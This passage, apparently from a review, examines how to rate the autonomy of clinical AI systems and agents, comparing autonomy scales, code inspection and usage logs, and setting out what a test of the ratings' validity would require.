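How much such a system works out for itself also depends on its setup. A hospital can give the model a complete dosing table to follow or only the aim of keeping the patient alive. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, *Prof Valmed*, which in 2025 became the first language-model product certified in Europe as a Class IIb device, searches for answers in a curated database of guidelines. The same underlying model would have more latitude if it had access to the open web. The clinician's decision space is no longer fixed either, because she can ask for alternatives if she thinks to.

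### Roles, code and logs

Researchers who work on AI agents have responded by rating the user's role instead of the product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out five levels, which the TrustX framework has adopted for agents that organisations build themselves:

- At L1 the user is an operator and directs every action.
- At L2 the user is a collaborator who plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point.
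- At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads, but asks for expertise and preferences.
- At L4 the user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission.
- At L5 the user is an observer who can monitor the agent and switch it off but has no other way to intervene.

This scale suits changing settings better because one agent can be at L2 for one task and L4 for another. It also includes design questions for each level. One question at L4 is how to prevent "meaningless approvals", which can also occur when a doctor signs orders without reading them.

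The same terms already mean different things in different sources. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, compares this scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and contributes only when a human calls on it. On the newer scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. A hospital that bought a "consultant-level" agent could get either kind. The compendium also defines L4 more narrowly than the original does, saying that the agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve. The original would require an agent to stop before prescribing a dangerous drug, but the compendium's wording would not if the agent could prescribe it without difficulty.

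In healthcare it is also unclear who the user is. In Utah's prescription programme, the patient answers the software's questions, and in the first phase a physician approved each renewal. The physician was an approver, but the patient could never approve anything. The scale's examples for L4 include agents that write software, and those for L5 include one that automates scientific research. None of these is clinical, and there seems to be no published study of how well assessors agree when they apply the scale to clinical agents.

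In code inspection, an assessor examines the program around the model. The assessor lists the tools the agent can call, whether each can change something or only read information, which actions require approval, how many steps the agent may take before it must stop, and whether it can alter its own permissions. For the sepsis agent, the assessor would look for the rule that exempts low doses from a doctor's signature. The inspection can take place before any patient is involved, and the developer can repeat it for each new version. It cannot show how the model will use its tools, and it becomes out of date if the hospital later changes a setting.

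Usage logs record each action the agent takes, so an assessor can calculate how many tasks it finished without human input, how many steps it took between interventions, and how often people refused to approve an action. As with override rates, an assessor can't tell from a high approval rate whether the agent is good or the doctors have stopped reading what they approve. Logs also record errors too late to prevent them.

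Logs have had some use in healthcare. Utah published how often Doctronic's software passed a case to a physician and how often physicians disagreed with it, but did not use these figures to rate its autonomy. No one seems to have rated clinical agents from their code. A hospital could use the approaches together, because a conflict between them could reveal a problem that no single source would. For example, the documents might describe the doctor as an approver, while the code allows automatic approval and the logs show that staff switch it on every night.

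### What a test of validity would need

A test would have to begin with raters who had no part in devising the schemes. They would rate the same systems from the same evidence, without seeing each other's answers. Simple percentage agreement would not be enough, because raters often agree by chance when most systems belong to one category. If two people each put surgical robots at levels 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions the review found (86%, 8% and 6%), but assigned the levels at random, they would still agree on about 75% of robots. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

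kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agreed on 90% of the robots, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.60, which is much less impressive than 90% agreement.

The shared cases should include difficult ones, such as the retinal screener, triage software, and one language model in several configurations. Raters should apply every scheme to every case so that researchers can see which schemes rank systems in the same order. This would be better evidence than a table of three examples. Researchers should also give raters the logs for some cases and only the label for others, to see how much the ratings depend on the source.

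Consistent ratings could still be useless, so researchers would need to check them against something that matters to patients or staff, most obviously harm. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a finding that devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, and researchers could similarly compare recall rates across levels of autonomy. A possible starting point is *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, in which a language model extracted information from 1,227 FDA decision summaries and analysed 1,841 reports of problems with devices. If a model also assigned the autonomy ratings, researchers would have to check a sample of them against human ratings.

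Reports of harm are hard to interpret, however. The Macquarie team analysed 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices, and a single mammography device accounted for 184 of them. The reports do not show how often clinicians used each device, so a safe device in wide use can look worse than a dangerous one simply because it generates more reports. Only 18 events (7%) arose from how people used a device, but 10 of them harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 that began with the device itself. A rating based only on a device's documents would miss these problems with use.

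The comparison would also have to account for the risk of the task. According to the review of surgical robots, risk ultimately depends on the procedure. Regulators may permit more autonomy where mistakes do little damage, as Utah did with acne creams, and this alone could make autonomous products appear safer than assistive ones. The small number of devices is another problem. Of the 104 devices in the follow-up survey, about 54 were assistive and 22 made autonomous decisions. If 5% of the assistive devices and 10% of the autonomous ones were recalled, there would be about three recalls in the first group and two in the second, far too few to distinguish a doubled risk from chance.

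Workload is easier to measure, and the available figures suggest that levels predict it poorly. ChestLink and IDx-DR are both at level 3 in the table above. ChestLink would have closed 8.5% of the radiographs in the Danish study, while IDx-DR gave 68% of the participants in its trial a negative result, with no need for a specialist. The patients and tasks were different, but a hospital that planned its staffing from the level alone would have expected both products to reduce workload equally. The billing categories might predict workload better, since the AMA designed them around physicians' work. Researchers could test this by timing clinicians with and without products from each category.
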